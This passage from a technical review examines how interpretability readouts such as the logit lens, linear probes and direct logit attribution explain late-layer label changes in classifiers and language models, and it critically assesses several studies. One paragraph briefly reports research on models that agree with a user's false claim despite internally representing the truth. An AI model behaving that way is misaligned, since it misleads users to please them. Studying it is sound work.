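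Halawi and colleagues next sought to find the individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. An induction head finds an earlier passage similar to the current one and copies what came after it. They call a head that does this with wrong labels a "false induction head". Such a head must attend to the labels in the examples, mainly those that follow inputs of the same class as the new input, and raise the probability of the labels it attends to. In a toy task where the examples labelled vegetables as "sport", one such head, given "beet", attended to "sport" after "tomato", "garlic" and "kale".

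They scored each head by its attention to the labels of same-class examples, minus its average attention to the labels of each other class. The scores were low in early layers and increased around the critical layer. They took the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total. On average, these heads raised the wrong label's logit by 6.5 more than the right one's, compared with −0.04 for random sets of five heads.

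Setting these five heads to zero closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and wrong examples across the 14 datasets, and barely reduced accuracy when the examples were correct. Removing five random heads barely helped. This is strong evidence that the heads cause part of the late change, especially because the researchers chose them using only the toy task. When half the example labels were correct, the results were less consistent. The gap shrank by an average of 15.1%, but it widened on a hate-speech dataset and on one that tests whether one sentence follows from another.

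More than half of the gap remained in the main test. Halawi and colleagues suggest that they may have missed some components, or that zeroing a head may disrupt the network by producing unusual vectors. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) supports the first explanation because it identifies two further groups of heads that help process false examples.

These results don't show how many individual verdicts flipped, because the accuracies include the median correction for label bias and may not reflect the labels the models actually gave.

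### Eight examples with the same label

Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, tested a more extreme prompt. In the main task, all eight examples had the label "cat", and the model then had to label a description of a dog, such as "barks, fetches sticks". Accuracy was 12% or lower in all six models, compared with 51% to 86% with balanced examples.

The logit lens appears to show a reversal in Llama-3.2-1B, with accuracy falling from about 100% at layers 9 to 11 to 0% by layer 14. Liu concludes that the model computes the correct answer and later layers override it.

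I would be cautious about the first half of that conclusion.

The accuracy figure covers only descriptions of dogs, so a lens that ranked "dog" above "cat" for every input at those layers would also score 100%. The balanced prompt makes this more plausible, because its accuracy also fell from about 100% to 49%, even though it contained no misleading examples. Liu argues that comparing the two prompts cancels any bias in the lens. This supports the measured difference between the prompts, but it doesn't show that the model had found the right answer. Applying the lens to descriptions of cats at the same layers would help show whether it had.

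The second half has better support. Copying attention activations from a run with good examples into the five most effective layers recovered 89% of the gap. In Pythia-1B, patching three attention layers recovered 98%. But zeroing the heads that most promoted "cat" didn't help, and it reduced accuracy on balanced prompts.

### Counting letters

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* reports a late change that occurs without misleading examples in the prompt. It has Llama, Qwen and Gemma models complete sentences such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answers to the 10,000 prompts are split equally among 1, 2 and 3, so guessing would give 33% accuracy, and the models scored close to that. Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered "1", while Llama spread its answers fairly evenly.

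Linear probes could still recover the count. Their accuracy at the word's last token was above 80% in most layers, even on words they had not seen in training, and whether or not the model's answer was right. But the probes for Qwen2.5-3B stayed below 80% at the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, so some of the information was lost between the two positions.

To look for late suppression, the researchers used the logit lens to track a gap:

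gap = P(the model's answer) − P(the correct answer).

In Qwen2.5-3B, the MLP block in the second-to-last layer widened the gap by about 4 percentage points. Attention in the final layer added 9 points, and the final MLP added another 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all of the effect came from the final MLP, which added 7.5 points, while the final attention block added only 0.2.

These numbers are weaker evidence of suppression than they seem. They come from about 100 runs, all of which ended in a wrong answer, so the gap had to end above zero. If neither answer had much probability in the early layers, the gap started near zero and some later layer had to widen it. The gap can widen while the correct answer becomes more likely, as long as the wrong answer gains more. This may have happened in Qwen, where the final layer raised the probability of the model's usual answer by about 30 points. If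 that figure and the 17-point increase in the gap come from the same runs, the correct answer gained about 13 points.

Activation patching gives some further support. Copying in one final-layer head's output from a run where the model favoured the correct count made Qwen2.5-3B's result 10% to 15% worse. A more direct test would remove the late components and check whether the correct count returns.

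Like a classifier, the models chose among three single-token answers, but they were close to guessing, whereas a useful sentiment classifier is usually right. Probes also recovered the correct count best at the word itself, not at the position that produces the answer, so they don't establish that the correct answer ever ranked first at that position. The study is therefore better evidence that late layers can favour a default answer than that they overturn a correct verdict.

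### Four possible causes

A late change of label could come from copying, a preference for certain words, suppression, or translating a choice into the required word. These causes can overlap, but they should produce different patterns.

| Cause | Pattern across many inputs | Effect of changing the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Copying from context | Late layers favour labels or opinions that appear in the prompt | Removing or correcting the examples should reduce the change |
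| Preference for a label word | Late layers favour the same word by a similar amount on most inputs | Renaming the labels should alter the change |
| Suppression by late blocks | The same few blocks lower the leading label's score | Depends on what triggers the suppression |
| Translation into the required word | The label words carry little information until the verdict appears | Renaming the labels may alter the timing but not the underlying choice |

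Copying is the explanation with the strongest support, which comes from Halawi and colleagues' experiments removing attention heads. It needn't involve one particular wrong label. When Liu labelled the examples with a mixture of five nonsense words, four models gave those words a combined 42% to 67% of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2%.

A user's opinion in the prompt can have a similar effect, but not in every model. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) studied models that agree with a user's false claim. Its logit-lens analysis of three models found a large mid-layer peak (127% excess) in Gemma-2-2B and none in Llama-3.1-70B. Pandey links the difference to scale, but three models are too few to establish a general trend.

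A preference for certain label words can come from training as well as from the prompt. Zhao and colleagues (2021), whose work Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal summarise, found that language models favour words common in training data, labels frequent in the prompt's examples, and the label of the last example. Correcting for these biases raised accuracy by up to 30 points. These results concern final outputs, so they don't show that the preference arises in late layers. The counting models' tendency to answer "1" is closer to a late-layer example.

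This cause is easy to check for. Suppose the last two layers of a safety filter move the margin towards "safe" by 1.2 on average, and by 1.3 on a message whose label flips. Those layers shifted that message by about the usual amount, and its label flipped because "unsafe" had only a narrow lead before them.

Suppression describes what happened more than it explains it. A falling margin doesn't establish suppression, because the rival label's score may have risen instead. Suppression can also be correct behaviour. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies a 28-layer model told not to use a particular word. The word's probability peaked around layer 25 and then fell when the model followed the instruction, but kept rising when it didn't. A safety filter might likewise at first rank "unsafe" highest for a recipe that mentions a knife, then correct this in its last layers.

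With translation, the early leader may be a default rather than a judgement about the input. A model might score "A" highest until it looks up the letter of its chosen option. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) identified "correct letter heads" in the language model Chinchilla that help with this lookup by promoting the chosen option's letter. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) notes that this behaviour doesn't fully carry over to symbols other than A to D.

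The Hard Decision Layer study has some of the clearest evidence that label words affect when a model settles on a label. On the same QASC questions, Qwen's accuracy rose from 0.70 after the jump to 0.72 at the final layer with letters as labels, and from 0.57 to 0.77 with Roman numerals. Only the labels had changed, so much of the late improvement with Roman numerals probably came from producing the right symbol rather than from further processing of the question.

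## How can a real change of label be told from an artefact of the readout?

The leading label can change between layers either because the classifier's evidence has changed or because the readout misreads one of the layers. A readout that doesn't match a layer can give the wrong label even when the layer contains almost all the information needed for the verdict. The clearest published example comes from particle physics.

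### A jet classifier that seems to decide in one step

Proton collisions produce narrow sprays of particles called jets. In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rai and Ganguly trained a transformer to distinguish jets produced by top quarks from those produced by light quarks or gluons. They used simulated jets, half of them from top quarks, and represented each as a list of up to 200 particles. They trained the model on 200,000 jets and tested it on another 50,000.

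The model is a small version of the Particle Transformer from Qu, Li and Qian's *Particle Transformer for Jet Tagging* (2022). Each particle becomes a vector of 128 numbers and passes through four particle layers, where the particles exchange information by attention. The class token enters only after these layers and collects information from the particles in two class-attention blocks. The output head computes two logits from the class token. The model has about 1.3 million parameters and an AUC of 0.979, meaning it scores a random top jet above a random non-top jet 97.9% of the time.

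Rai and Ganguly read the particle layers by averaging the particle vectors at each depth and applying the model's final normalisation and head. They also fitted a separate logistic regression to the same averages, using 7,000 jets for training and 3,000 for testing.

| Position in the network | Logit-lens AUC | Per-layer probe AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Particle embeddings, before any attention | 0.575 | 0.918 |
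| Particle layer 1 | 0.366 | 0.971 |
| Particle layer 2 | 0.541 | 0.974 |
| Particle layer 3 | 0.801 | 0.976 |
| Particle layer 4 | 0.111 | 0.977 |
| Class-attention block 1 | 0.973 | 0.976 |
| Class-attention block 2 | 0.979 | 0.978 |

The probe already reaches an AUC of 0.971 after the first particle layer and barely improves after that. Under the logit lens alone, however, the model appears to make its whole decision in the first class-attention block, where the AUC jumps by 0.862. The margins give the same impression, averaging close to zero for both kinds of jet throughout the particle layers and then separating to about +3.7 for top jets and −2.5 for the others.

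### Why 0.111 is not a failure to find anything

A readout with no information about the class would have an AUC of about 0.5. At particle layer 4, the lens ranks the pair the wrong way round 88.9% of the time, so reversing the sign of its score would give an AUC of 0.889. The averaged vectors therefore separate the classes along the direction the head uses, but top jets lie towards the "other" end. The probe's AUC of 0.977 is higher still, so the head's direction isn't just the best direction reversed.

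The lens readings in the particle layers fall on both sides of 0.5 in no obvious order. If a few directions account for most of the variation among a layer's vectors, and one of them separates the classes, even a random direction can rank the jets very well or very badly by luck. The readings therefore needn't mean that evidence for "top" built up by layer 3 and collapsed at layer 4.

An AUC also doesn't measure how many labels are wrong. Adding 5 to every margin would label nearly all the jets "top" without changing the AUC. So the AUC could be 0.111 whether most of the labels are wrong or every jet gets the same label. The study doesn't report how many jets changed label.

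Rai and Ganguly conclude that the first class-attention block performs a "basis rotation". The class information is already in the particle vectors, and the block re-expresses it in directions that the head can use, so what looked like a sudden decision was mostly a change of basis. "Rotation" is a little too specific, since they didn't measure one and the block also sets how much to take from each particle. Their results support the weaker claim that the block adds almost no information that a linear probe can find. The probe's AUC is 0.977 before the block and 0.976 after it, each with a standard error of roughly 0.003 on 3,000 test jets.

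### Reservations about the comparison

The researchers chose to average the particle vectors, but the model's own head receives only the class token, so the mismatch is less surprising. The usual argument for the logit lens is that later blocks add to the same vector the head will receive. That argument doesn't apply here, because particle information reaches the class token only through the attention matrices of the class-attention blocks, which can map any direction to any other. If the two blocks added nothing, the head would receive the class token's starting vector, which is identical for every jet, and the AUC would be exactly 0.5. The 0.111 is therefore not a logit-lens reading in the usual sense. A BERT or Vision Transformer classifier has its class token from the start and may show a much smaller mismatch.

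The probe can't show which information the model uses. It reaches an AUC of 0.918 on the particle embeddings, before the model combines information from different particles. The average vector then reflects only features of single particles, such as their energies and angles. AUC alone supports an early decision at layer 1 no better than it supports the odd claim that the classifier has mostly reached its verdict at the embeddings.

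### Do the circuit tests settle it?

Rai and Ganguly also switched off each of the 16 attention heads in the particle layers, one at a time, and measured how far the average margin fell on 5,000 top jets. They did this in five models trained from different random starts, and the results varied little between them. Switching off the most important head, in the first layer, lowered the margin by 1.49, and switching off a head in the second layer lowered it by 1.47. These are large effects, since the average margin on top jets is about 3.7. They are good evidence that the verdict depends on the early particle layers, but they don't show that it depends on the particular direction the probe found.

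The other circuit tests are less convincing. With only the six most important heads switched on, the AUC was 0.953, or 97.3% of the full model's. But 8 of 200 random sets of six heads did at least as well, and the random sets averaged 0.869. The most important head alone gave 0.868, which the paper reports as 88.6% of full performance. A linear probe on the embeddings scores higher than that without any attention.

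Another test copied one head's output from a normal run into a run on a scrambled jet, then divided the change in the margin by the average difference in margin between the two runs. That difference was only −0.068, partly because the replacement particles came from the same mix of jets. Dividing by such a small number makes modest effects look large. The top head's score of +4.25 corresponds to a shift of about 0.29 in the margin, while the gap between the two classes is about 6.2. The signs of the six heads' effects are more trustworthy than their sizes, because the signs stayed the same under a second kind of scrambling.

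Rai and Ganguly's evidence of redundancy between heads may come from a coding error. They removed heads in pairs and inferred redundancy wherever the joint damage was smaller than the sum of the separate damages. But in all four pairs from the same layer, the joint damage is within 0.001 of the damage from removing one of the heads alone, which can be calculated from the published sums. This would happen if switching off the second head switched the first one back on. Redundant heads should in any case cause more damage jointly than the sum of their separate damages, because either one can compensate for the loss of the other until both are removed.

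### The same mismatch in a language model

Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, found a readout mismatch at the position that the head uses. Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer language model, had to count items in a passage, such as cats. A linear probe on the last position's vector at layer 2 gave the right count 96.0% of the time after rounding. On similar prompts, the logit lens was most accurate at layer 26, where it picked the right number (from 1 to 20) 41.6% of the time. The model's final output was right 38.6% of the time.

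The paper's main result is a starker contrast between the probe and the lens, but it is less relevant here. The paper averages the vectors at every mention of the item. From that average, a probe explains 99.7% of the variance in the count, while the lens is right at most 23.4% of the time. Garcia acknowledges that the average is synthetic, because no single position in the model holds it. The jet study's averaged particle vectors have the same problem.

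The proposed cause is that the count direction is almost perpendicular to the head's rows for number words. The cosine between them (1 for parallel directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) averaged 0.016 in absolute value, against 0.013 for random directions. As a control, a probe for the word the model was about to produce had a cosine of 0.115. However, two simpler ways of finding the count direction gave 0.038 and 0.040, about three times the random figure. The choice between two numbers also depends on the difference between their rows, which this comparison doesn't test.

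When Garcia retrained only the head's nine rows for the digits 1 to 9, accuracy among those digits rose from 13.7% to 60.7%, so the final vector must have contained count information that the original rows missed. In the jet classifier, a later block aligns the information with the head, and the mismatch before that block creates a false flip. In the counting model, the later layers align it only partly, and many verdicts are wrong.

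Milder mismatches can change the layer at which a decision seems to begin without changing the layer at which the label flips. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traces how a model that has read "the best of times" comes to predict "worst". The components responsible look like noise until layers 9 to 11 with the logit lens, but are legible from layer 3 with the tuned lens. Even with the tuned lens, "worst" becomes the top prediction only in layers 9 to 11. The agreement between the two lenses makes this late change more credible.

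### Scale, constant preferences and near ties

A label can also flip without any mismatch in direction. Suppose a head has no normalisation, and write the vector as a length k times a fixed direction u. With w for the difference between the two labels' rows and b for the difference between their constants, the margin is

m = k (w · u) + b.

If b is zero, a longer vector makes the classifier more confident but can't change the leading label. If b and w · u have opposite signs, the label changes when the length passes

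k* = −b / (w · u).

With w · u = 0.2 and b = −1, the label changes when the vector's length passes 5. A vector of length 3 has a margin of −0.4, and one of length 10 in the same direction has a margin of +1.0.

Normalisation removes this effect when the whole vector grows, but not when a block adds a long component unrelated to the labels. That component raises σ, the standard deviation that the normalisation divides by. The constant c then has more influence on the margin and can flip the label, as shown earlier for the logit lens. A simple test is to recompute every layer's margin with the final layer's σ. If a flip disappears, it came from scale. Many recent language models have no constants in the head or the final normalisation, so c is zero and scale can't change which of two labels scores higher.

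Row length can still change which token scores highest across the whole vocabulary. When Garcia tripled the length of the nine digit rows, the right digit beat every other token on 26.5% of prompts, up from 0%. Accuracy among the digits alone stayed at about 27%.

A constant bias toward one label in the readout can look like an early decision. If a comment filter's layer-3 margin (toxic minus benign) averages −2.0 and hardly varies, the readout is "benign" for every comment. The filter then seems to decide early on every benign comment and to flip late on every toxic one. The biased logit-lens readings that Belrose and colleagues measured could easily produce this pattern. Halawi and colleagues found that without their correction for label bias, GPT-J's early-layer accuracies were much noisier and sometimes no better than the baseline. Even without it, the late loss of accuracy still appeared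 on most datasets, which is reassuring about their main result.

Finally, a margin near zero can change sign for trivial reasons. Suppose refitting a probe on resampled data moves a particular input's margin by about 0.3 (one standard deviation). About 37% of refits will give the opposite label if the true margin is 0.1, but only about 0.1% will if it is 0.9. The logit lens has no fitted weights to resample, but rewording the input without changing its meaning can still move the margin.

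When the lens reads the correct answer at a few scattered layers, it is easy to conclude mistakenly that the model had the answer and then lost it. On prompts that the counting model got wrong, the lens picked the right number at an average of 2.4 of the 36 layers, compared with 1.8 expected from guessing among 20 numbers. On prompts that the model got right, the average was 15.5 layers.

### Checks, from cheapest to most expensive

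The first check, described earlier, is to compare the readout at the last layer with the classifier's real logits. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) confirms that the two match for a prompted fake-news detector. A match rules out mistakes in applying the head at the output, but not a mismatch between the head and earlier layers.

The next step is to apply a second readout to the same vectors and inputs, ideally a probe trained on the classifier's verdicts. If the probe predicts the verdict well at a layer where the lens favours the other label, the lens reading is not evidence that the information was missing. This check exposed the false jump in the jet classifier. The abrupt jumps in the Hard Decision Layer study rest on the logit lens alone and have yet to be checked this way. Agreement between the readouts also helps locate a mismatch. In the jet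 classifier, they differed by at most 0.003 after the class-attention blocks, so the mismatch was confined to the particle layers.

Then the researcher removes each layer's average preference, using a reference set of typical inputs. Adding back the final layer's average keeps the verdict itself unchanged:

adjusted m(ℓ) = m(ℓ) − average m(ℓ) + average m(L).

In the comment filter, suppose a comment has a margin of −1.2 at layer 3, where the average is −2.0, and the average final margin is −0.5. Subtracting the layer-3 average and adding the final average gives an adjusted margin of +0.3, so the comment already leaned "toxic" compared with others, and its late flip was an artefact of the constant preference. For a single input, *Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) suggests subtracting the vector of a closely matched prompt instead, before applying the lens. This cancels generic words that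 the lens would show for almost any input.

Trained readouts also need a control that shuffles the labels before fitting the probe, to show whether the procedure finds patterns where none exist. In the counting study, probes fitted to shuffled counts explained none of the variance on average, compared with 99% for real counts. As with control tasks, passing this test rules out a flaw in the fitting but doesn't show that the network computed anything.

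An untrained network tests for that. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to photographs in a dead fish. The paper fitted sentiment probes to every layer of a pretrained BERT and to 100 copies with random weights. All the pretrained layers beat guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies, although later layers did show a rising advantage. With B untrained copies, the p-value is

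p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the real model) / (B + 1).

Twenty copies are enough for a p-value just below 0.05. The BERT result shows that probe accuracy above chance can come from the input rather than from anything the network has learned, since averaged random vectors still carry traces of which words a review contains. It therefore doesn't show that the model lacks information about sentiment. The same control would help interpret the jet probe's 0.918 at the embeddings.

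After these controls, each margin needs a measure of uncertainty. The researcher can refit a probe on a few hundred resampled training sets and record the input's margins each time. A flip is worth explaining if the earlier margin stays clearly on one side of zero and the final margin is clearly on the other. This test rules out near ties and flips caused by the particular training sample. Varying arbitrary choices in the analysis also helps. The fake-news study calculated confidence over the whole vocabulary and over the two answer letters alone. The large effects agreed, but the sign of one small effect was unreliable, and the paper bases no claim on it.

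Repeating the analysis over seeds, which means retraining the network from different random starts, matters most for claims about a type of classifier, since a flip in one deployed model can be real even if it occurs in no other model. Tuomi compared five networks that differed only in their starting weights. All five distinguished the same two kinds of input, but the top ten words the lens showed for that distinction overlapped by only 0.08. Rai and Ganguly trained five jet classifiers but ran the layer probes on only one. If the change-of-basis explanation is right, the probe's AUC should be similar in the other four, while the logit lens could give almost any value at particle layer 4.

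## Which layers and components moved the class margin?

Once a flip has passed these checks, a researcher can work out which blocks produced it. The standard method, direct logit attribution, splits the final margin into one contribution for each block. It needs only the vectors saved from a single run, and the contributions plus a constant add up exactly to the final margin. But each contribution includes only the block's direct effect on the output head and leaves out its influence on later blocks.

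### Splitting the final margin

The simplest case is a model that normalises before each block and has a linear head, such as a Vision Transformer. Its attention and MLP blocks are numbered from 1 to 2L in the order they run, and block j adds a vector o(j) at the class token. The final vector h(L) is the starting vector h(0) plus all these outputs.

A researcher can fold everything in the final normalisation into the head except the division by the standard deviation σ. Take the difference between the two labels' rows, w(A) − w(B), multiply each entry by the matching learned scale, and subtract the mean of the results from each. Calling this new vector u and the learned shifts β, the final margin is

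u · h(L) / σ + c, where c = (w(A) − w(B)) · β + b(A) − b(B).

Replacing h(L) with its parts gives

final margin = u · h(0)/σ + u · o(1)/σ + … + u · o(2L)/σ + c.

Each fraction is a direct contribution, positive if it favours label A and negative if it favours label B. The sum is exact because every term has the same σ, which the model computed from the complete final vector. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) derives the same result for a language model whose normalisation does not subtract the mean or add shifts.

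The split can be extended to individual attention heads and MLP neurons, since an attention block's output is a sum over its heads and an MLP's is a sum over its neurons. The class token's starting vector is the same for every input, so its term changes only with σ and mostly reflects a fixed preference for one label. With more than two labels, the split covers one pair at a time, and the natural comparison is with the label that led before the flip.

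### Why the lens readings give a different split

It is tempting to skip all this and subtract each logit-lens margin from the next. Write S(ℓ) for u · h(ℓ), the score before division. The lens margin after layer ℓ is S(ℓ)/σ(ℓ) + c, and the change from the layer before is

[S(ℓ) − S(ℓ−1)] / σ(ℓ) + S(ℓ−1) · [1/σ(ℓ) − 1/σ(ℓ−1)].

The first part is what layer ℓ wrote, divided by that layer's own σ instead of the final one. The second part is rescaling, the effect of scale described earlier, which increases or decreases the weight of the existing evidence.

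The six-layer toxicity classifier from earlier shows the difference. Its margin for the marathon comment fell from 1.4 after layer 4 to 0.5 after layer 5 and −0.8 after layer 6. To split these falls further, we treat the pooler as linear for now, assume the model normalises before each block, and set c to zero. We also assume σ is 4 after layers 4 and 5, and 5 after layer 6. The scores in the table are invented to match the earlier margins.

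| Part | Score written | Change in lens margin | Direct contribution to final margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting vector and layers 1 to 4 | +5.6 | +1.4 | +1.12 |
| Layer 5 | −3.6 | −0.9 | −0.72 |
| Layer 6, attention | −7.5 | −1.5 | −1.50 |
| Layer 6, MLP | +1.5 | +0.3 | +0.30 |
| Layer 6, rescaling | none | −0.1 | none |
| Total | −4.0 | −0.8 | −0.80 |

The margin falls by 1.3 at layer 6. Attention pushes it strongly towards "benign", and the MLP pushes it back slightly. Dividing the remaining score of 2.0 by 5 instead of 4 accounts for 0.1 of the fall.

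The two columns of margins have the same total but can lead to different conclusions. The earlier calculation from lens margins implied that the comment would have stayed "toxic", at +0.1, without layer 5's fall of 0.9. But if layer 5 had written nothing and layer 6 had still written the same vectors, the score would have been 5.6 − 7.5 + 1.5 = −0.4, which is "benign" whatever σ is. The calculation from scores is easier to interpret because it keeps the blocks' outputs fixed, while the calculation from lens margins fixes layer 6's change in margin, which depends partly on the score layer 6 receives.

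### How much does fixing the scale matter?

The model computes σ from a vector that includes each block's output, so removing a block would also change σ. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error from ignoring this change for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small. To get the true direct effect, they subtracted a head's output from the final vector, normalised what was left and compared the logits. The fixed-scale estimates missed the true effects by 49% of their average size (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). The error was zero in a copy of the model that they had fine-tuned to use a constant in place of σ.

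An error of 49% sounds alarming, but they measured the logit of the correct next token, and the error in a margin is probably smaller. If a component has score s and removing it changes σ to σ′, the error in the margin is

(S − s) · (1/σ − 1/σ′).

In a single logit, part of the remaining score S − s may be common to every token. Subtracting one label's logit from the other's cancels that part. In the example, removing layer 6's attention leaves a score of 3.5. The margin would be 0.70 with σ fixed at 5, or 0.78 if σ fell to 4.5. The label would be "toxic" in both cases.

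*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compares logit-lens readings of individual neurons with the effect of changing only their direct path to the output. The two methods gave the same pattern but different magnitudes. A researcher can probably trust a fixed-scale split to find the largest contributions, but should recompute the scale σ before reporting their exact sizes.

Some components act mainly through σ, so the fixed-scale split misses them. Baroni and colleagues studied three "confidence neurons" in the last MLP of GPT-2 Medium, which have large output weights but affect all the logits about equally. Replacing each neuron's activation with its average made the original model's predictions worse but had no effect in the version without σ. In a two-label classifier, such a neuron would have a direct contribution near zero but could shrink every other contribution. This could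 flip the verdict if the constant c favours one label.

### BERT's repeated normalisation and its pooler

BERT normalises after every block, so a block's output passes through its own normalisation and all the later ones before it reaches the head. Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, show that BERT's final vector is still an exact sum. If g(j) and s(j) are the learned scales and the standard deviation of the normalisation after block j, that block's output contributes

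[g(j) × … × g(2L)] × o(j) / [s(j) × … × s(2L)].

The products of g and o are taken entry by entry. In a 12-layer BERT, the first attention block's output goes through 24 normalisations and the last MLP's through only one. For illustration, if every s were 1.2 and every g were 1, those 24 normalisations would divide the first block's output by about 80. An early block's small direct contribution may therefore reflect the number of later normalisations as much as the block's original output.

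Mickus and colleagues grouped the learned constants and mean subtractions into one term and measured its share of the whole vector as the dot product of the two divided by the vector's squared length. This term made up as much as 23% of BERT's output vector, compared with 4.5% for the input embedding. Most of the term varies between inputs because the model divides it by standard deviations that depend on the input, so a researcher comparing two comments should recalculate it for each.

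BERT's pooler is harder to split because its tanh is non-linear. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, replace the curve with a straight line from the origin through the point the model actually reached. If an input t to tanh has the parts t₁, t₂ and so on, part i gets

t(i) × tanh(t) / t,

and the parts add up to tanh(t). They use this to divide each label's logit among the input tokens, but the same line can divide it among layers.

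This preserves the total but is a poor guide to how the output would change without a given part. Suppose t is 2, the sum of +3 from one block and −1 from another. Since tanh(2) is about 0.96, the line assigns them +1.45 and −0.48. But removing the second block would raise the output only 0.03, to tanh(3), or about 0.995. For BERT-style classifiers, any large contribution is worth checking by removing that part and recomputing the pooler. In the toxicity example, the rescaling row would also have to include changes in the slopes of these lines between layers 5 and 6.

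Modarressi and colleagues have evidence that the head is worth including. They masked the tokens that their method ranked as most important and measured how far the predicted label's probability fell. Leaving the head out of the calculation weakened this result more than leaving out the MLPs or the constants did. However, the test only assessed how well the method ranks tokens, and a method that does this well could still divide the margin badly between layers.

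### IG-Lens

*IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) splits a token's final probability across layers, which readers may find easier to understand than direct attribution's split of a margin. The method builds on integrated gradients, which explains a change in a function's output by adding up the function's gradient along a path between two inputs.

Here the function f(h) is the probability that the logit lens gives the token at a vector h. The path starts at a baseline, the average vector over all positions in the text, and runs in straight lines through the vectors after a chosen set of layers, ending at the last. Each layer gets the integral of the gradient over the segment that ends at it. The integral of a gradient between two points equals the difference between the function's values there, so

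contribution of layer ℓ = f(h(ℓ)) − f(h(previous chosen layer)).

Adding these up cancels every intermediate value and leaves f(h(L)) − f(baseline), the total change in probability. This sum is exact even though softmax and normalisation are non-linear.

Each term after the first is therefore the difference between two logit-lens probabilities. Nguyen's default version adds up the changes in f over small steps instead of calculating gradients, and the differences are the same however many steps it uses. So IG-Lens has the same problems as the logit lens, including readout mismatch, and it can't separate what a layer added from rescaling. For the probability of "toxic" on the marathon comment, IG-Lens assigns −0.18 to layer 5 and −0.31 to layer 6.

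The result depends on which layers are included, but not on the route taken between two neighbouring vectors. Leaving out layer 5, for example, would attribute the full −0.49 to layer 6. Measuring changes in softmax probability also gives more weight to layers near the point where the margin crosses zero. A 0.9 fall in the margin lowers the probability by 0.22 when it goes from +0.45 to −0.45, but by only 0.01 when it goes from 5.0 to 4.1. The margin is therefore a better unit for explaining a flip, because a layer could remove most of a large early lead while barely changing the probability.

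The published evidence is thin. Nguyen applied IG-Lens to one question, "What is the capital of Vietnam?", and the answer Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave. The word "capital" got 0.959 of its probability at layer 12, and the second half of "Hanoi" got 0.59 at layer 16, the last layer. But layer 12 appears to be the lowest layer chosen. If so, its term covers everything from the baseline up to layer 12, and "capital" could have become readable much earlier. "Capital" also lost 0.081 at layer 14 and regained 0.080 at layer 15. A running total of absolute changes would hide this small reversal.

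Numerical checks confirmed that the terms add up, with identical results for 4 and 64 steps per segment. These checks don't show whether the terms are meaningful, because the sum would be just as exact if the intermediate vectors were random. Nguyen acknowledges this limitation and proposes testing whether disabling the layers with large terms does the most damage, but doesn't report results.

### What direct contributions leave out

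Nguyen is clear that IG-Lens ignores any effect a layer has through later blocks, and recommends direct attribution to readers who want a layer's total causal effect. But direct attribution doesn't measure that either. McGrath and colleagues define three effects of replacing a component's output:

- The **total effect** is the change in the model's output when every later component recomputes its own output in response.
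- The **direct effect** is the change when every other component keeps its original output.
- The **indirect effect** is the change when the component itself keeps its original output but the others behave as if it had been replaced.

With σ fixed, a component's direct contribution is the amount the margin falls when the component's output is set to zero and later blocks' outputs are held fixed. The total effect also includes the resulting changes in later blocks' outputs. A block can contribute directly only at the position the classification head reads, which is the class token in most classifiers. If layer 3 encodes at the word "monster" that the comment is a joke, and attention in layer 6 carries this information to the class token, the split attributes the effect only to layer 6.

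McGrath and colleagues compared the direct and total effects of layers in a 32-layer language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts. They measured effects on the logit of the model's top token and took replacement outputs from other prompts. The two measures disagreed in most layers. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, while the last layers' effects were almost entirely direct. Direct attribution will therefore tend to attribute a late flip to late layers, even when an earlier layer caused it.

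*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) shows that the opposite error is also possible, using a four-layer language model. Six attention heads in the third layer remove about 91% of a vector that one head in the first layer writes to the residual stream. When the researchers removed the first-layer head's output from the input to those six heads, most of the vector remained. They suggest that the erasure serves to free up space for other information.

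Direct attribution makes this housekeeping look as if components are pushing towards different answers. The model completes "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" with "bottom", and the first-layer head seems to raise the score for "bottom" relative to "top". But its contribution was about the same when Janiak and colleagues fed the head unrelated text, so it can't have depended on the meaning of the sentence. In a classifier, the same pattern would look like early evidence for "toxic" that a later layer cancelled. Comparing each block's contribution with its average over many inputs would reveal such a case, because a contribution that hardly varies can't explain why the verdict flipped for one comment and not another.

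A component that clearly writes label words may still play a different role in the verdict. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu's *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) searched the weights of four language models for neurons and other directions that promote or suppress words for "true" or "false". It swapped each one's activation with its value on a matching statement of the opposite kind and measured the effect on the model's true-or-false verdict. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect. Many of the others had no effect or pushed against the verdict. Direct attribution is more informative than the weights alone because it includes how strongly each component was active on the input, but it still leaves out how later blocks respond to its output.

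The missing effects are hard to recover by tracing a late block's contribution back to the blocks that supplied its input. The tracing is simple for attention if the attention weights stay fixed, but MLPs are non-linear. When Mickus and colleagues fitted a linear map to each of BERT's MLP blocks, the maps left 30% to 60% of the variation in the outputs unexplained.

In the toxicity example, layer 5's direct contribution is −0.72, but its total effect also depends on how later layers respond when its output is removed. The vectors saved from the original run don't show that response. Suppose layer 6's attention pattern depends on layer 5's output, and without it layer 6's attention writes −3.0 instead of −7.5. With σ still at 5, the final margin would be +0.82, so layer 5's total effect would be −1.62, more than twice its direct contribution. If layer 6's attention instead compensated by writing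 −11.0, the margin would be −0.78 and layer 5 would have almost no total effect.

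## Does intervening where the flip appears change the verdict?

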